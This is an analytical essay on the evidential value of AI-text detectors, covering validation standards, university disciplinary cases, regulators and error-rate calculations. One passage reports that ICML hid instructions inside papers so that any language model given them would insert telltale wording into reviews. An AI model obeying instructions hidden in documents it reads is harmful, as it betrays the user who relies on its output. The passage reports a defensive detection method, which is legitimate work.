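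PCAST distinguished a method's foundational validity from its validity as applied. A method has foundational validity if studies by more than one group have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with measured error rates that suit its intended use. It is valid as applied if the expert used it properly in the case, reports its false-positive rate and sensitivity, and shows that the test samples were relevant to the facts. If a method's false-positive rate is 1 in 50, the expert may not imply that the rate is lower. Where a method relies heavily on an examiner's judgment, the only adequate test is to give many examiners samples whose source the organisers know and count the wrong answers.

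Many forensic practitioners objected that experience, training and accreditation could also establish a method's validity. Some fingerprint specialists compared themselves to doctors, who often rely on judgment to treat patients. PCAST (2017) answered that a doctor acts with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit. None of the objectors could name an alternative to testing. PCAST also warned that firearms studies in which the true source was always among the options sometimes underestimated the false-positive rate by a factor of more than 100.

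*Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* (Hicklin and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test for handwriting. The study gave 86 professional examiners samples chosen to resemble casework, and most of the examiners agreed that they did. On pairs by different writers, the examiners wrongly declared a match in 114 of 3,713 decisions (3.1%), and 42 of the 86 made at least one such error.

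Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that the total included 547 inconclusive decisions, in effect counting them as correct. Without them the rate is 3.6%. The researchers also counted only definite conclusions as errors, so the rate left out cases where an examiner wrongly concluded that the suspect had "probably written" the text. Leaving out these errors matters more than including the inconclusive decisions, because a jury may well convict on "probably". Detector vendors must also decide how to count "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts, and their error rates are hard to interpret if they don't explain what they decided.

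### Three lessons for authorship analysis

In *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis* (2022), the linguist Tim Grant writes that he compromised a 2004 analysis for the police before it began. On 12 August that year, when he had just finished his doctorate, an officer from London's anti-terrorism police telephoned him. The police had arrested a man they described as a high-value terrorist and would have to release him in forty hours unless they could prove that he had written a document of about thirty pages. Grant gathered three colleagues, and the police drove them to Scotland Yard.

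Grant draws three lessons from the history of forensic science: irrelevant information about a case biases analysts, methods need validation, and experts should use the logic of the likelihood ratio to reason about identity. The call immediately exposed him to such irrelevant information, because he learned who the suspect was and which answer the police needed. To reduce this bias, PCAST recommends that fingerprint examiners record the features of the crime-scene print before they look at the suspect's. A linguist could likewise list the features of a disputed text before opening the known writing, and a colleague could withhold the detector's score until then.

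Grant proposes that researchers validate the protocol for answering a particular kind of question, rather than a program or a general approach. This suits detectors well because a school's protocol includes steps that a vendor's test of its software doesn't cover, such as how a teacher picks the essays to check and what happens after a borderline score.

### Juola's protocol and its measured odds

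Patrick Juola, who worked on the Rowling case, saw the lack of agreed standards as one of the field's main weaknesses. He proposed a standard procedure in *The Rowling Case* and later refined it:

1. Collect writing by the suspected author and by about ten others, who serve as distractors.
2. Compare the disputed text with all eleven in five ways: vocabulary, word lengths, four-character sequences, the 50 most frequent words, and punctuation.
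3. Note the suspect's rank in each comparison, from 1 for the closest match to 11, and add the ranks.
4. Work out how often a total that low would arise by chance. Below 5% counts as a strong indication that the suspect wrote the text.

The last step assumes that the five comparisons are independent. Juola makes the same assumption in his slide presentation *Error Treatment in Forensic Authorship Attribution*, where a 30% error rate for one test becomes 9% for two and 2.7% for three. He took the 30% from the 2015 contest run by PAN, which organises yearly competitions in authorship analysis. The contest had 1,265 problems with documents averaging 641 words. The best program on English texts had an AUROC of 0.811 and scored 0.757 on a version of accuracy that gives some credit for declining to answer.

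Juola (2018), in *Large-Scale Accuracy Benchmark Results for Juola's Authorship Verification Protocols*, then tested the whole procedure on nearly 4,000 bloggers. The procedure gave its strongest verdict, "strong indication", to 2,948 of the same-author pairs and 748 of the different-author pairs. The 748 are 19% of the different-author pairs, compared with the 5% expected if the tests were independent. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 4, not the 15 that independence would imply. If four people are equally likely to have written an email, a "strong indication" against one of them raises the probability that they wrote it from 25% to 57%. A ratio of 15 would have raised it to 83%.

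The labels lower down the scale were also misleading. An "inconclusive" result was more than three times as common for texts by different authors as for texts by the same author, so it is evidence against the suspect's authorship. The figure of 4 may be too high, because each same-author pair came from a single blog, where subject and tone probably changed little. Still, Juola published a result that undercut his own calculation, and an expert who uses the protocol on similar texts can now report a measured ratio.

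### What a validation file for a detector would contain

A court or a disciplinary panel could ask for a file of this kind before relying on a detector's verdict. It would hold:

- The version of the program, its settings and its threshold, so that somebody else can repeat the result, with a plain statement of what the percentage on the screen measures.
- A description of the test texts: language, genre, length, date, the writers' backgrounds, and how the testers know who wrote them. The texts must not have been in the training data.
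- The FPR and the detection rate for each kind of text, as counts and with margins of error.
- The same rates after grammar correction, translation, paraphrasing and humanizing, for human as well as machine text.
- The treatment of mixed, low-confidence and missing verdicts.
- The distribution of scores for both kinds of text, from which an expert can work out the ratio for the score in the case. A text just over the threshold is weaker evidence than one far above it.

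The size of the test limits the likelihood ratio it can support. If a detector flags none of 300 archived human-written essays, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 1%. Even if the detector caught every machine-written essay, the test would not support a ratio above about 100, whereas dividing by the observed rate of zero would give an infinite ratio.

An institution can do part of this testing itself. The low false-positive rates in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* come from applications submitted before ChatGPT's release, so they fit those applicants, that genre and those questions. The rates rose when the researchers counted applicants instead of essays, because each applicant submits several. The researchers could not measure how much machine text the detectors missed, because nobody knew which later applicants had used a chatbot. An archive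 of old applications therefore supplies only the denominator of the likelihood ratio. To estimate the numerator, the institution would have to get current models to answer the same questions.

Watermarks also need a file, even though a formula can give their FPR. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tested open-source versions of three schemes. The SynthID version, which was not Google's own system, flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4%). Before any paraphrasing, the three schemes missed 70% to 83% of marked texts, though each was tested on only 30. Tamim and Khan require that outsiders can compute both error rates and that results repeat from one session to the next. Their score out of 60 worked less well, because the scheme with the most misses scored 40 and qualified as "conditionally" ready for court, although none of its detections survived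 paraphrasing. A panel should read the error rates and ignore any total score.

No vendor appears to publish a complete file. Pangram and GPTZero come closest because they share data from their own benchmarks, but neither provides likelihood ratios for a given population of writers.

Mikros doubts that current detectors meet the reliability requirements for expert evidence. He relies largely on error rates from 2023, and the best commercial detectors have since improved enough to weaken his argument when the text is long, unedited English prose.

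## How universities, publishers and regulators have treated detector results

Universities and editors have had to decide what to do with detector scores without validation data for the detectors. The most detailed records of their decisions come from students who contested them.

### Newby v. Adelphi University

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, handed in an essay for a course on world civilization at Adelphi, a private university in New York State. A tutor from the university's support programme for students with autism and similar conditions had helped him. The professor gave the essay zero. Turnitin's detector had scored it as 100% AI-generated, and the professor reported Newby for producing it with Grammarly, a program that corrects prose and can also generate it. According to the report, Newby said he had used Grammarly but that AI had not fabricated the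 essay. The case then went as follows:

1. Newby denied the charge in writing. His parents had run the essay through two other detectors, Grammarly's own and ZeroGPT, and both gave a 0% chance that AI wrote it.
2. On 3 December the university's academic integrity officer notified Newby that he was responsible. He had 30 days to attend a plagiarism workshop, or the university would block his registration.
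3. The next day the professor emailed Newby that he had expected the officer's team to reach its own decision. Instead, he wrote, the system seemed to hold students responsible by default unless they objected again. He encouraged Newby to do so.
4. Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal two days later.

Orion Newby's parents hired a lawyer after he was accused of AI plagiarism at Adelphi University, because a second offence could have meant expulsion, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*. In January 2026, Justice Marber annulled the finding in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* and ordered Adelphi to expunge it from his record. New York courts give private universities wide discretion over discipline. They ask whether a decision had a sound basis and whether the university substantially followed its own rules.

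Adelphi failed on both counts. Marber held that the professor's email undermined the charge and left the finding without a valid basis. The university's code of conduct also promised students an adviser of their choice, a meaningful opportunity to be heard, and findings based on the preponderance of the information. Newby had no adviser, the officer did not consider the two contrary detector results, and the appeal was not meaningful because it went to the person who made the original decision. Adelphi argued that only its academic integrity code applied, but the code of conduct made no exception for plagiarism cases.

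CBS News reported that the court found Newby had not used AI to cheat, but the decision contains no such finding and does not rule on Turnitin's accuracy. Marber read the email generously, since it mostly criticised the procedure and did not mention the 100% score. The parents' two results may be weak evidence, because anyone can keep trying detectors until one gives the result they want. But an officer who accepts one detector's score should at least explain why two others don't count.

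### An expulsion that survived in court

*U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) describes the much fuller hearing given to Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics at the University of Minnesota. In August 2024 Yang took an exam that allowed class materials but no AI tools. The four graders suspected he had used a chatbot, and one of them put the questions into an AI program and found its answers comparable to his. Yang sent a 35-page denial and chose a formal hearing, where an advocate represented him and both sides cross-examined witnesses. The panel unanimously concluded that he had more likely than not used AI, and expelled him.

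Yang complained that the university had put an AI-probability score into evidence, but the panel relied on the graders' ability to recognise AI-written work, not on detectors. It also pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony. In February 2026 the Minnesota Court of Appeals held that this was substantial evidence.

The irrelevant sources are stronger evidence than the graders' judgment that a chatbot wrote the answers, because anyone can check whether a source is irrelevant. The account of the case gives no sign that anyone had measured how often the graders mistake a person's answers for a chatbot's. A panel that would reject a detector with no known error rate has little reason to accept a professor's judgment when its error rate is also unknown.

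As a public university, Minnesota must also respect the constitutional right to due process. Yang objected that he received a link to some of the AI-generated evidence only at the end of the hearing, but the court noted that he had known about the evidence for months and had been able to challenge it. A federal court dismissed another of his suits in October 2025. It found that notice of the charge, an advocate, a chance to present evidence and an appeal were sufficient, according to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025). Neither court decided for itself whether Yang had used AI.

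### Complaints to the English and Welsh ombudsman

Students in England and Wales can take a complaint to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) after their university's own process ends. According to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*, the OIA published summaries of six complaints about alleged AI use on 15 July 2025, many of them involving detection software. The table covers four of the six. A viva is an oral examination on the submitted work.

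| Student | What the university relied on | What it did wrong | Decision on the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic student | A detector report and a comparison with earlier essays | Withheld some of the comparison evidence and did not properly consider planning notes | Upheld |
| International student who used Grammarly | A Turnitin flag and a weak viva | Shared no evidence before the viva and did not ask how the student had worked | Upheld |
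| International student who searched for synonyms | A Turnitin flag and a viva | Misreported the viva as an admission and did not consider drafts | Partly upheld |
| Student with an undeclared use of AI | An admission in the viva | Nothing that changed the result | Not upheld |

The OIA reports that the university reconsidered the autistic student's case and found no misconduct. The same software had flagged an earlier essay by this student, which the university had accepted as genuine.

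In the third case in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), the panel believed the student had confessed to translating and paraphrasing with AI. The transcript shows only that the student had used Google to find synonyms because English was not their first language. The panel may have misread the student's account because it had already seen the detector's flag, a kind of bias that forensic scientists try to prevent. The university also never asked whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native writers. The OIA accepted the university's separate finding of collusion as reasonable, because another person had given the student more help than the proofreading rules allowed.

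The OIA let only the last of these four AI findings stand. In that case, the student had told the viva examiners that AI had helped write the dissertation, had agreed that the AI material was not referenced, and had not declared it on the submission form.

These complaints are a small and unusual sample. In its *Casework note*, the ombudsman (the OIA) describes the number of AI complaints as low and suggests that students who receive a light penalty may not bother to complain.

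### Standards of proof and the right to answer

Most of these bodies decide cases on the balance of probabilities, which American universities call the preponderance of the evidence. Under this standard, a panel may find against a student if misconduct is more likely than not. Some American universities instead require clear and convincing evidence, which means that misconduct must be highly probable. This standard has no official percentage, but lawyers often put it at around 75%.

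In the earlier class, where 10% of essays are machine-written, a flag needs a likelihood ratio above 9 to make machine authorship more than 50% likely, and above 27 to make it more than 75% likely. A Binoculars flag on an unedited essay has a ratio of 74, which exceeds both thresholds. If every student had used a paraphraser, the ratio would be about 5, too low for either. A stricter standard therefore protects students only if the panel knows the detector's error rates for the kind of text it is judging.

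The standard also applies to all the evidence together, so ignoring a student's drafts can change the result. Suppose that 80% of honest students can produce convincing drafts, but only 5% of those who used a chatbot can. An honest student is then 16 times as likely to produce such drafts, and having them lowers the probability of machine authorship after a Binoculars flag from 89% to 34%. If 40% of the chatbot users could produce them, the probability would fall only to 80%.

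The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* warns that common AI tools can easily generate drafts and revision histories. At Sydney, the university bears the burden of proof, and staff may not treat silence or missing drafts as a sign of guilt. The university also does not accept detector scores or academics' instincts, on their own, as credible evidence.

The OIA expects a university to tell an accused student in writing which rule they may have broken and why it thinks so, and to share all relevant evidence, including detector reports, so that the student can answer it. If the university compares the essay with earlier work, it should identify that work so that the student can explain the differences. A viva should cover how the student prepared the essay as well as what it says, and examiners should allow for the time that has passed since the student wrote it.

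A university can formally accept the burden of proof but in practice shift it to the student. RNZ (2025) carried an Australian report about a paramedic student at Australian Catholic University who submitted dozens of pages of evidence. The university's case rested on one detector report that marked 84% of the essay as AI-written. The student described handing over search history to avoid the cost of repeating the unit. According to ABC News, the university recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases in 2024, so even a modest share of mistaken allegations would affect hundreds of students.

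### Universities that dropped detectors

Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in August 2023. It reasoned that, at the 1% false-positive rate the company then reported, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the roughly 75,000 papers the university had run through Turnitin the year before (Do, 2026, *AI detectors and the fairness gap*).

That figure is an upper limit, because it is calculated as if every paper were human-written. At the 0.51% rate that Turnitin now gives for academic writing, the limit would be about 380. The calculation also leaves out correct flags, which a university would need to count before deciding whether the detector is worth having. Do, who runs an education-technology company, also cites a study that found no false positives among 160 genuine assignments. With a sample that small, the true rate could still be nearly 2%, so the result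 would not have reassured Vanderbilt.

Indiana University's Kelley School of Business also does not approve detectors, which it considers "highly unreliable" (Goldbach, 2026, *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*). In October, *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (Chopra, 2026) reported that US universities were still turning away from them. Kelley's description is too harsh for the best commercial detectors on long, unedited English prose, where recent audits found almost no false flags. It is fair for polished text and short answers, both of which students often submit.

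Goldbach thinks universities should assess the drafting process, which he considers the only thing a paraphrasing tool cannot fake. He founded a company that sells software for assessing it, and Sydney's warning about generated revision histories contradicts his claim.

### Universities that keep the score as a prompt

Other universities let staff use a score as a reason to look more closely. The University of Regina's *AI-Writing Detection Tools* (2025) treats a score as one supplementary factor, since neither instructors nor students can check how the detector reached it. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* lets staff ask students for drafts and notes and discuss the work with them, but staff may not allege misconduct at this preliminary stage.

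This approach makes appropriate use of a detector score, provided the conversation also produces evidence. The conversation has no effect on the outcome if a student explains the argument well and the teacher still treats the flag as decisive. Teachers may also break the rule under pressure. The Indiana Lawyer's *Case spotlights challenges in detecting AI in student work* reports that Nicole Lawtone-Bowles, who sued Purdue Global Law School to prevent her dismissal, points to a school policy that bars faculty from relying solely on detectors. The school declined to comment on the pending case.

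Permitted AI use makes detector scores even harder to interpret. Do cites a 2026 survey in which 94% of British undergraduates said they use generative AI for assessed work, and 12% put its text straight into what they submit. A detector that reacts to polishing could flag many students who use AI but don't submit its text directly. UTS's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) makes the same point about Australia, where a high score may reflect use that the student disclosed.

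### What regulators advise

Australia's higher-education regulator, TEQSA, has largely given up on detection as a safeguard. In its 2025 guide, it calls detecting generative AI with certainty "all but impossible", according to Future Campus' *TEQSA signals end to tolerance of AI assessment inertia*, and asks universities to redesign assessment. One option is to have several connected, secure assessment points across a degree where students demonstrate what they know. Disciplinary panels don't have to be certain, so the guide does not rule out using a detector score as part of a case.

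In England, the Office for Students and the charity Advance HE published research in November 2026 that drew on the views of 244 university staff and 91 students. According to Goldbach, it concluded that students can frequently use AI in ways nobody can reliably detect. This conclusion reflects participants' opinions, and the research did not test any detector.

Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) reviewed the misconduct procedures of all 140 British universities and found that they increasingly depend on declarations, vivas and admissions, with fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect. An admission avoids the problem of detector error rates only if it is genuine. A student who faces a frightening process and a light penalty for confessing has a reason to admit to something she didn't do.

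### Editors and publishers

NPR reported in October 2026 that some editors screen submissions with detectors. A magazine can decline a story for any reason or none, so a rejected freelancer gets no hearing, has no right to see the score and often doesn't know that anyone ran a detector.

A false flag therefore harms almost only the writer, and the editor is unlikely to discover the mistake. A university at least hears from students who appeal. If many publishers use the same detector, a writer whose style triggers it will be wrongly flagged by each of them, and may conclude that the stories are bad. Editors could reduce the harm with little effort by telling writers about the screening and reading flagged work before rejecting it.

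### The Workado order

American regulators have so far acted against a vendor's advertising, not against anyone's use of detector scores. Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, advertised its detector as 98% accurate on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude (Federal Register, 2025). In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, and its consumer-protection director said the product "did no better than a coin toss".

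If the test used equal numbers of human and machine texts, 53% accuracy means that the detection rate was only six percentage points above the false-positive rate. For example, a detector that flagged 50% of machine texts and 44% of human texts would have 53% accuracy, and its flags would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. The advertised 98% accuracy would require a gap of 96 points.

The FTC alleged that Workado had trained or fine-tuned the model behind its detector to classify only academic writing, although the company said it had also used blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The detector may therefore have done better on student essays than on the web pages its customers wanted to check, but the FTC's announcement includes no accuracy figure for essays.

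The FTC's commissioners approved the final order against Workado by 3 votes to 0, on 28 August 2025 according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the order, and report on its compliance after one year and then annually for three more years. A violation can cost up to $53,088.

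The order sets no minimum accuracy and does not require Workado to publish a false-positive rate. It binds only Workado, so a university that buys from another vendor still has to ask for the evidence itself.

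## What error rates would justify which uses

A university has to decide whether the error rates its vendor reports are low enough. That depends on what it will do with a flag and how much worse it considers a false accusation than a missed machine text.

### Weighing a false accusation against a miss

Let p be the probability that a flagged text is machine-written, C the cost of a false accusation and M the cost of a miss. If the university accuses the writer, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. If it lets the text pass, its expected cost is p × M. Accusing is the cheaper choice when

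p > C / (C + M)

The probability needed to justify an accusation depends only on how much worse a false accusation is than a missed case. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a false accusation is ten times worse, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%, and if it is a hundred times worse, the threshold is about 99%.

Using a flag's likelihood ratio and a base rate b, the rule becomes

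FPR < detection rate × b/(1 − b) × M/C

The table gives the highest FPR that satisfies it. Good detectors typically have a detection rate of 90% on unedited text, and Binoculars had a rate of 30% after synonym swaps.

| Base rate | Accusation 10 times worse, 90% detected | 10 times worse, 30% detected | 100 times worse, 90% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.47% | 0.16% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 2.3% | 0.75% | 0.23% |
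| 50% | 9% | 3% | 0.9% |

The bottom row shows a weakness of the rule. In a class of 1,000 where half the essays are machine-written, the rule would allow a 9% FPR, or 45 false accusations, because the correct accusations outweigh them. An honest student's risk would then depend on how many of her classmates cheat. A fixed cap on the FPR would limit her risk to the same level in any class, so an institution has reason to adopt a cap as well as the rule.

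The rule also needs a base rate, which nobody knows for a particular class. A cautious panel would use the lowest plausible figure. C also varies from student to student. Ardito points out that an international student found guilty may have visa problems, and detectors may wrongly flag some of these students most often. An institution should therefore do the calculation for the group that would suffer most.

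### Testing the same person many times

Suppose a school checks every essay with a detector that has a 1% FPR, and an honest student hands in 40 essays over her degree. If the errors are independent, she has a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of being falsely flagged at least once. To keep that chance at 1%, the FPR per essay would have to be 0.025%.

If the detector's errors are not independent, it falsely flags fewer students but flags some of them repeatedly. A second flag on the same student therefore doesn't confirm the first unless the panel knows how often the detector repeats a mistake on the same person.

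Using several detectors on one text can also raise the false positive rate (FPR). *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* describes 23 detectors, each trained on the output of one model version and set to a 1% FPR. When a flag from any of them counted, they flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. If their errors had been fully independent, they would have flagged about 21%.

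Requiring two detectors to agree lowers the false positive rate, provided they work differently. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran Binoculars and Open Pangram, a small public model from Pangram, on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Both detectors flagged the same 5,278 pages (0.3%), close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. Requiring agreement also lowers the detection rate. Each detector caught about 72% of the machine texts in the RAID benchmark, and given how much their misses overlapped, both would catch roughly 58%. Two products from the same developer are less useful as a check on each other. The commercial Pangram 4 missed 36% of the machine texts that Open Pangram missed, but only 4% of those that Open Pangram caught.

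### What zero false flags can prove

If a detector's true FPR is f, the chance that it flags none of n human texts is (1 − f)ⁿ, or about e^(−fn), which falls to 5% when fn is about 3. A test with no false flags therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the FPR is below about 3/n. Supporting a claim that the FPR is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 human texts with no false flags. With one false flag, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim requires about 4,700 texts.

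| Human texts, none flagged | Highest FPR still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 12,000 | 0.025% |

The requirement applies to each group of writers separately, because 3,000 essays by native speakers don't show how a detector performs on essays by learners of English. A university that wants to promise a 0.1% error rate to each of five groups therefore needs about 15,000 essays, or more if many are by the same writers.

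Jabarian and Imas tested FPR caps as low as 0.01% on 1,992 human passages. To meet the 0.01% cap on that sample, a detector must flag none of the passages, and that shows only that its FPR is below about 0.15%. For the 100 restaurant reviews alone, having no false flags shows only that the FPR is below about 3%. The largest sample of human text for a commercial detector comes from Visokay and colleagues, who ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022. It flagged two, so its true FPR on such pages is probably below 0.03%. That is low enough for any row of the first table, but the sample included no student essays or text corrected by a chatbot.

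### Setting the cap on the right texts

Visokay and colleagues also show how a cap can fail. They set Open Pangram's threshold to give a 1% FPR on English benchmark texts. On web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. The false flags clustered within sites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates. Error rates can shift in the same way wherever an institution uses a threshold set on someone else's texts, as the Kazakh results in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* showed.

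A vendor's FPR may also cover only some of its scores. In *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection*, Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, writes that the rate for whole documents is below 1% when the program finds at least 20% AI writing. A teacher who acts on a score of 12% can't rely on that figure.

A new language model doesn't change how an existing detector scores untouched human writing, so the FPR stays the same and only the detection rate can fall. In the study of model turnover, Pangram 3.3.2 missed 6.5% of abstracts rewritten by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those rewritten by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. But an update to the detector can change both rates. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, just after the researchers finished testing it, so anyone who had validated that version had to validate a new one.

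### Five uses and what each requires

The next table applies the rule to five uses, assuming that a needless close reading does a fifth as much harm as a miss, a needless inquiry twice as much, and a wrongful penalty a hundred times as much. An institution that weighs these harms differently would need to calculate its own figures.

| Use | FPR | FPR in the worst-affected group | Edited text | Corroboration |
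|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating trends across many texts | Any known rate well below the detection rate | Measured and corrected for in each group | Detection rate known for edited text and current models | None, if nobody acts on single texts |
| Choosing what to read closely | About 5% | About 10% | Misses are tolerable if readers also pick texts at random | Whatever the reader finds |
| Opening an inquiry | 1% for a single test, 0.1% if every essay is tested | The same | The same cap after any editing the rules allow | Drafts, version history and a conversation before any allegation |
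| Imposing a penalty | 0.1% | 0.1%, shown on at least 3,000 texts | The same cap, and a detection rate for the conduct alleged | Strong evidence independent of the score, and a hearing |
| Proof in court | No fixed figure; a measured rate with its margin of error | The rate for writers like this one | Rates for the editing each side describes | An expert, and evidence of who handled the text |

Someone tracking trends over thousands of texts can correct for a detector's errors if the error rates are known. The true share of machine text is (share flagged − FPR) / (detection rate − FPR). When a detector with a 5% FPR and a 65% detection rate flags 20% of texts, the true share is 15/60, or 25%. Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate model of the same kind, with separate error rates for different languages, lengths and types of site. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of web pages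 contained text that AI had written or edited. They were able to correct for even the 28.5% FPR on bilingual pages because they could measure it on pages from before 2022. The detection rate is the weaker part of such estimates. In the available tests on languages other than English, Open Pangram caught only 36% of machine text, and that text came from 2023 models.

If a needless reading is a fifth as bad as a miss, a flagged text is worth reading when the chance that it is machine-written is at least 17%. If 5% of texts are machine-written and the detector catches 90% of them, that threshold allows a false positive rate of up to 24%, so the practical limit is the reader's time. The conference ICLR rejects papers for extensive undisclosed use of a language model and penalises false claims whether or not a model produced them. According to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*,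 senior reviewers examine the flagged papers and use the detector's result only to sort them. If they find an invented reference, that reference is the evidence, and the author can contest it.

**Inquiry.** If a needless inquiry is twice as bad as a miss, an inquiry is justified only when the flagged text is at least 67% likely to be machine-written. If 5% of texts are machine-written, the false positive rate must be below 2.4% for a detector that catches 90% of them, and below 0.8% for one that catches 30%. A cap of 1% is a reasonable compromise for someone tested once, such as a job applicant. For a student tested 40 times, a cap of 0.1% keeps the chance of a needless inquiry across all the tests to about 4%.

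These caps have to hold for text with permitted corrections, and Saha and Feizi's results on lightly polished text suggest that current detectors may not meet them. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* found that when a model had polished a human-written review, Pangram labelled it human 74.7% of the time and GPTZero 10.5%. Under a ban on all AI use, Pangram would miss most of these violations. Under a rule that allows polishing, GPTZero's many "mixed" verdicts are harmless only if the organisers treat "mixed" as human. The researchers still judged the share of compliant reviewers flagged as "AI" to be unacceptable for every detector. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) recommends that developers build and test detectors for a particular use, because a detector meant to catch any AI involvement needs a different evaluation from one meant to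 catch mostly machine-written text.

If a wrongful penalty is a hundred times worse than a miss, a detector that catches 90% of machine texts needs a false positive rate below 0.05% when 5% of texts are machine-written, or below 0.23% when 20% are. If paraphrasing cuts the detection rate to 30%, those limits fall to 0.02% and 0.08%. Nobody has shown rates that low for edited student essays, so a score alone can't justify a penalty.

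NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, came close to treating it as sufficient. Its track for position papers allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. The organisers ran Pangram on passages of about 100 words and scored each paper by the share of its text in flagged passages. They rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the submissions, without a normal right of appeal:

- 77 papers because the score was at least 90%
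- 79 because it was at least 80% and there was a further ground, such as another rejected paper by one of the authors
- 22 because it was at least 50% and the authors had denied using AI or declared nothing

Another 123 papers scored from 80% to 90%, and their authors could appeal with a version history showing the text before and after AI edited it.

A score of 90% is much stronger evidence than one flagged passage, because a false positive would require the detector to make the same mistake throughout the paper. The organisers also checked 159 papers from a 2022 conference, before ChatGPT's release, and none scored even 50%. By the 3/n rule, that check alone is consistent with an FPR as high as 1.9%. Other tests of Pangram suggest a much lower rate for untouched academic prose. But the policy allowed copy-editing, and the organisers tested permitted uses on only ten samples. Pangram flagged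 none, but with so few samples the true rate could be as high as 26%. Because authors with the highest scores cannot appeal, the organisers are also unlikely to learn of any mistakes among them.

Another conference, ICML, rejected 497 papers because 398 reviewers connected with them had broken its rules on language models, according to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). The organisers identified these reviewers by hiding instructions in the papers they sent out, which prompted a model to put telltale wording in its review (Library Learning Space, 2026). A reviewer who wrote her own review would be very unlikely to use that wording by chance, however plain her English. The method works only when the organisers control the document that people are likely to give to a chatbot. Teachers could try it with essay questions, though students could avoid detection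 by retyping the question.

No false positive rate by itself makes a score admissible in court. Mikros calls for validation that measures errors and bias across diverse populations. A party also needs evidence, such as file histories or messages, to show who put the text through a model.

### Do honest writers pay while evaders escape?

Critics of detectors object that deliberate cheaters can evade them, while the errors fall on people who had no reason to hide anything. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested detection on 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, using Gemini 3 Flash to improve their prose or write new abstracts from the articles. The detector Pangram flagged none of the originals and 64% of the versions in which the model had only the abstract to improve. After the humanizer Undetectable AI rewrote the machine versions, Pangram flagged 1.5%.

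Suppose a school permits that kind of improvement, and the students who break its rules all use the humanizer. Honest students who use AI would be about 40 times as likely as the cheats to be flagged, so a flag would be evidence of innocence. The real difference is probably smaller. The instruction went beyond correcting grammar, because it asked for prose that sounded more human and required some changes. Nobody checked whether the humanized abstracts still made sense, and many cheats don't use a humanizer.

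### A strict cap and the best detector

Jabarian and Imas propose a cap on the false positive rate, which the institution rather than the vendor chooses and has to defend. Chicago Booth's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use* presents the cap as a way to weigh the benefits of detection against the risk of false accusations. In Jabarian and Imas's tests, Pangram could meet a cap of 0.5% with almost no loss of detection. They recommend a conservative cap for education and regular published audits, similar to stress tests for banks.

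A strict cap on the false positive rate (FPR) limits the harm to honest writers even when evasion is common. Suppose a class submits 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written, and paraphrasing and humanizers cut the detection rate to 10%. At a 1% FPR, the detector makes 10 correct flags and 9 false ones. At a 0.1% FPR, it makes about one false flag for every 10 correct ones.

The cap does not help catch the 90 who escape detection. The number who escape depends on the tool. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer texts that Jabarian and Imas put through the humanizer StealthGPT, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. The proposal also requires the institution to have human texts like those it will judge, including texts with permitted edits. Shill and Nandi recommend that every test report the rate of false flags on edited human text alongside the detection rate on edited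 machine text. If the cap leaves out false flags on edited human text, it does not protect people who use grammar tools.

### Scores only with other evidence

Many universities, and the researchers who tested Undetectable AI, would consider a detector score only alongside drafts, revision history, disclosed AI use and the writer's own explanation. The decision rule supports this policy. If 5% of texts are machine-written, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 74 raises the probability of machine authorship to 80%. That is below the 91% needed to justify an accusation when a false accusation is ten times worse than a miss.

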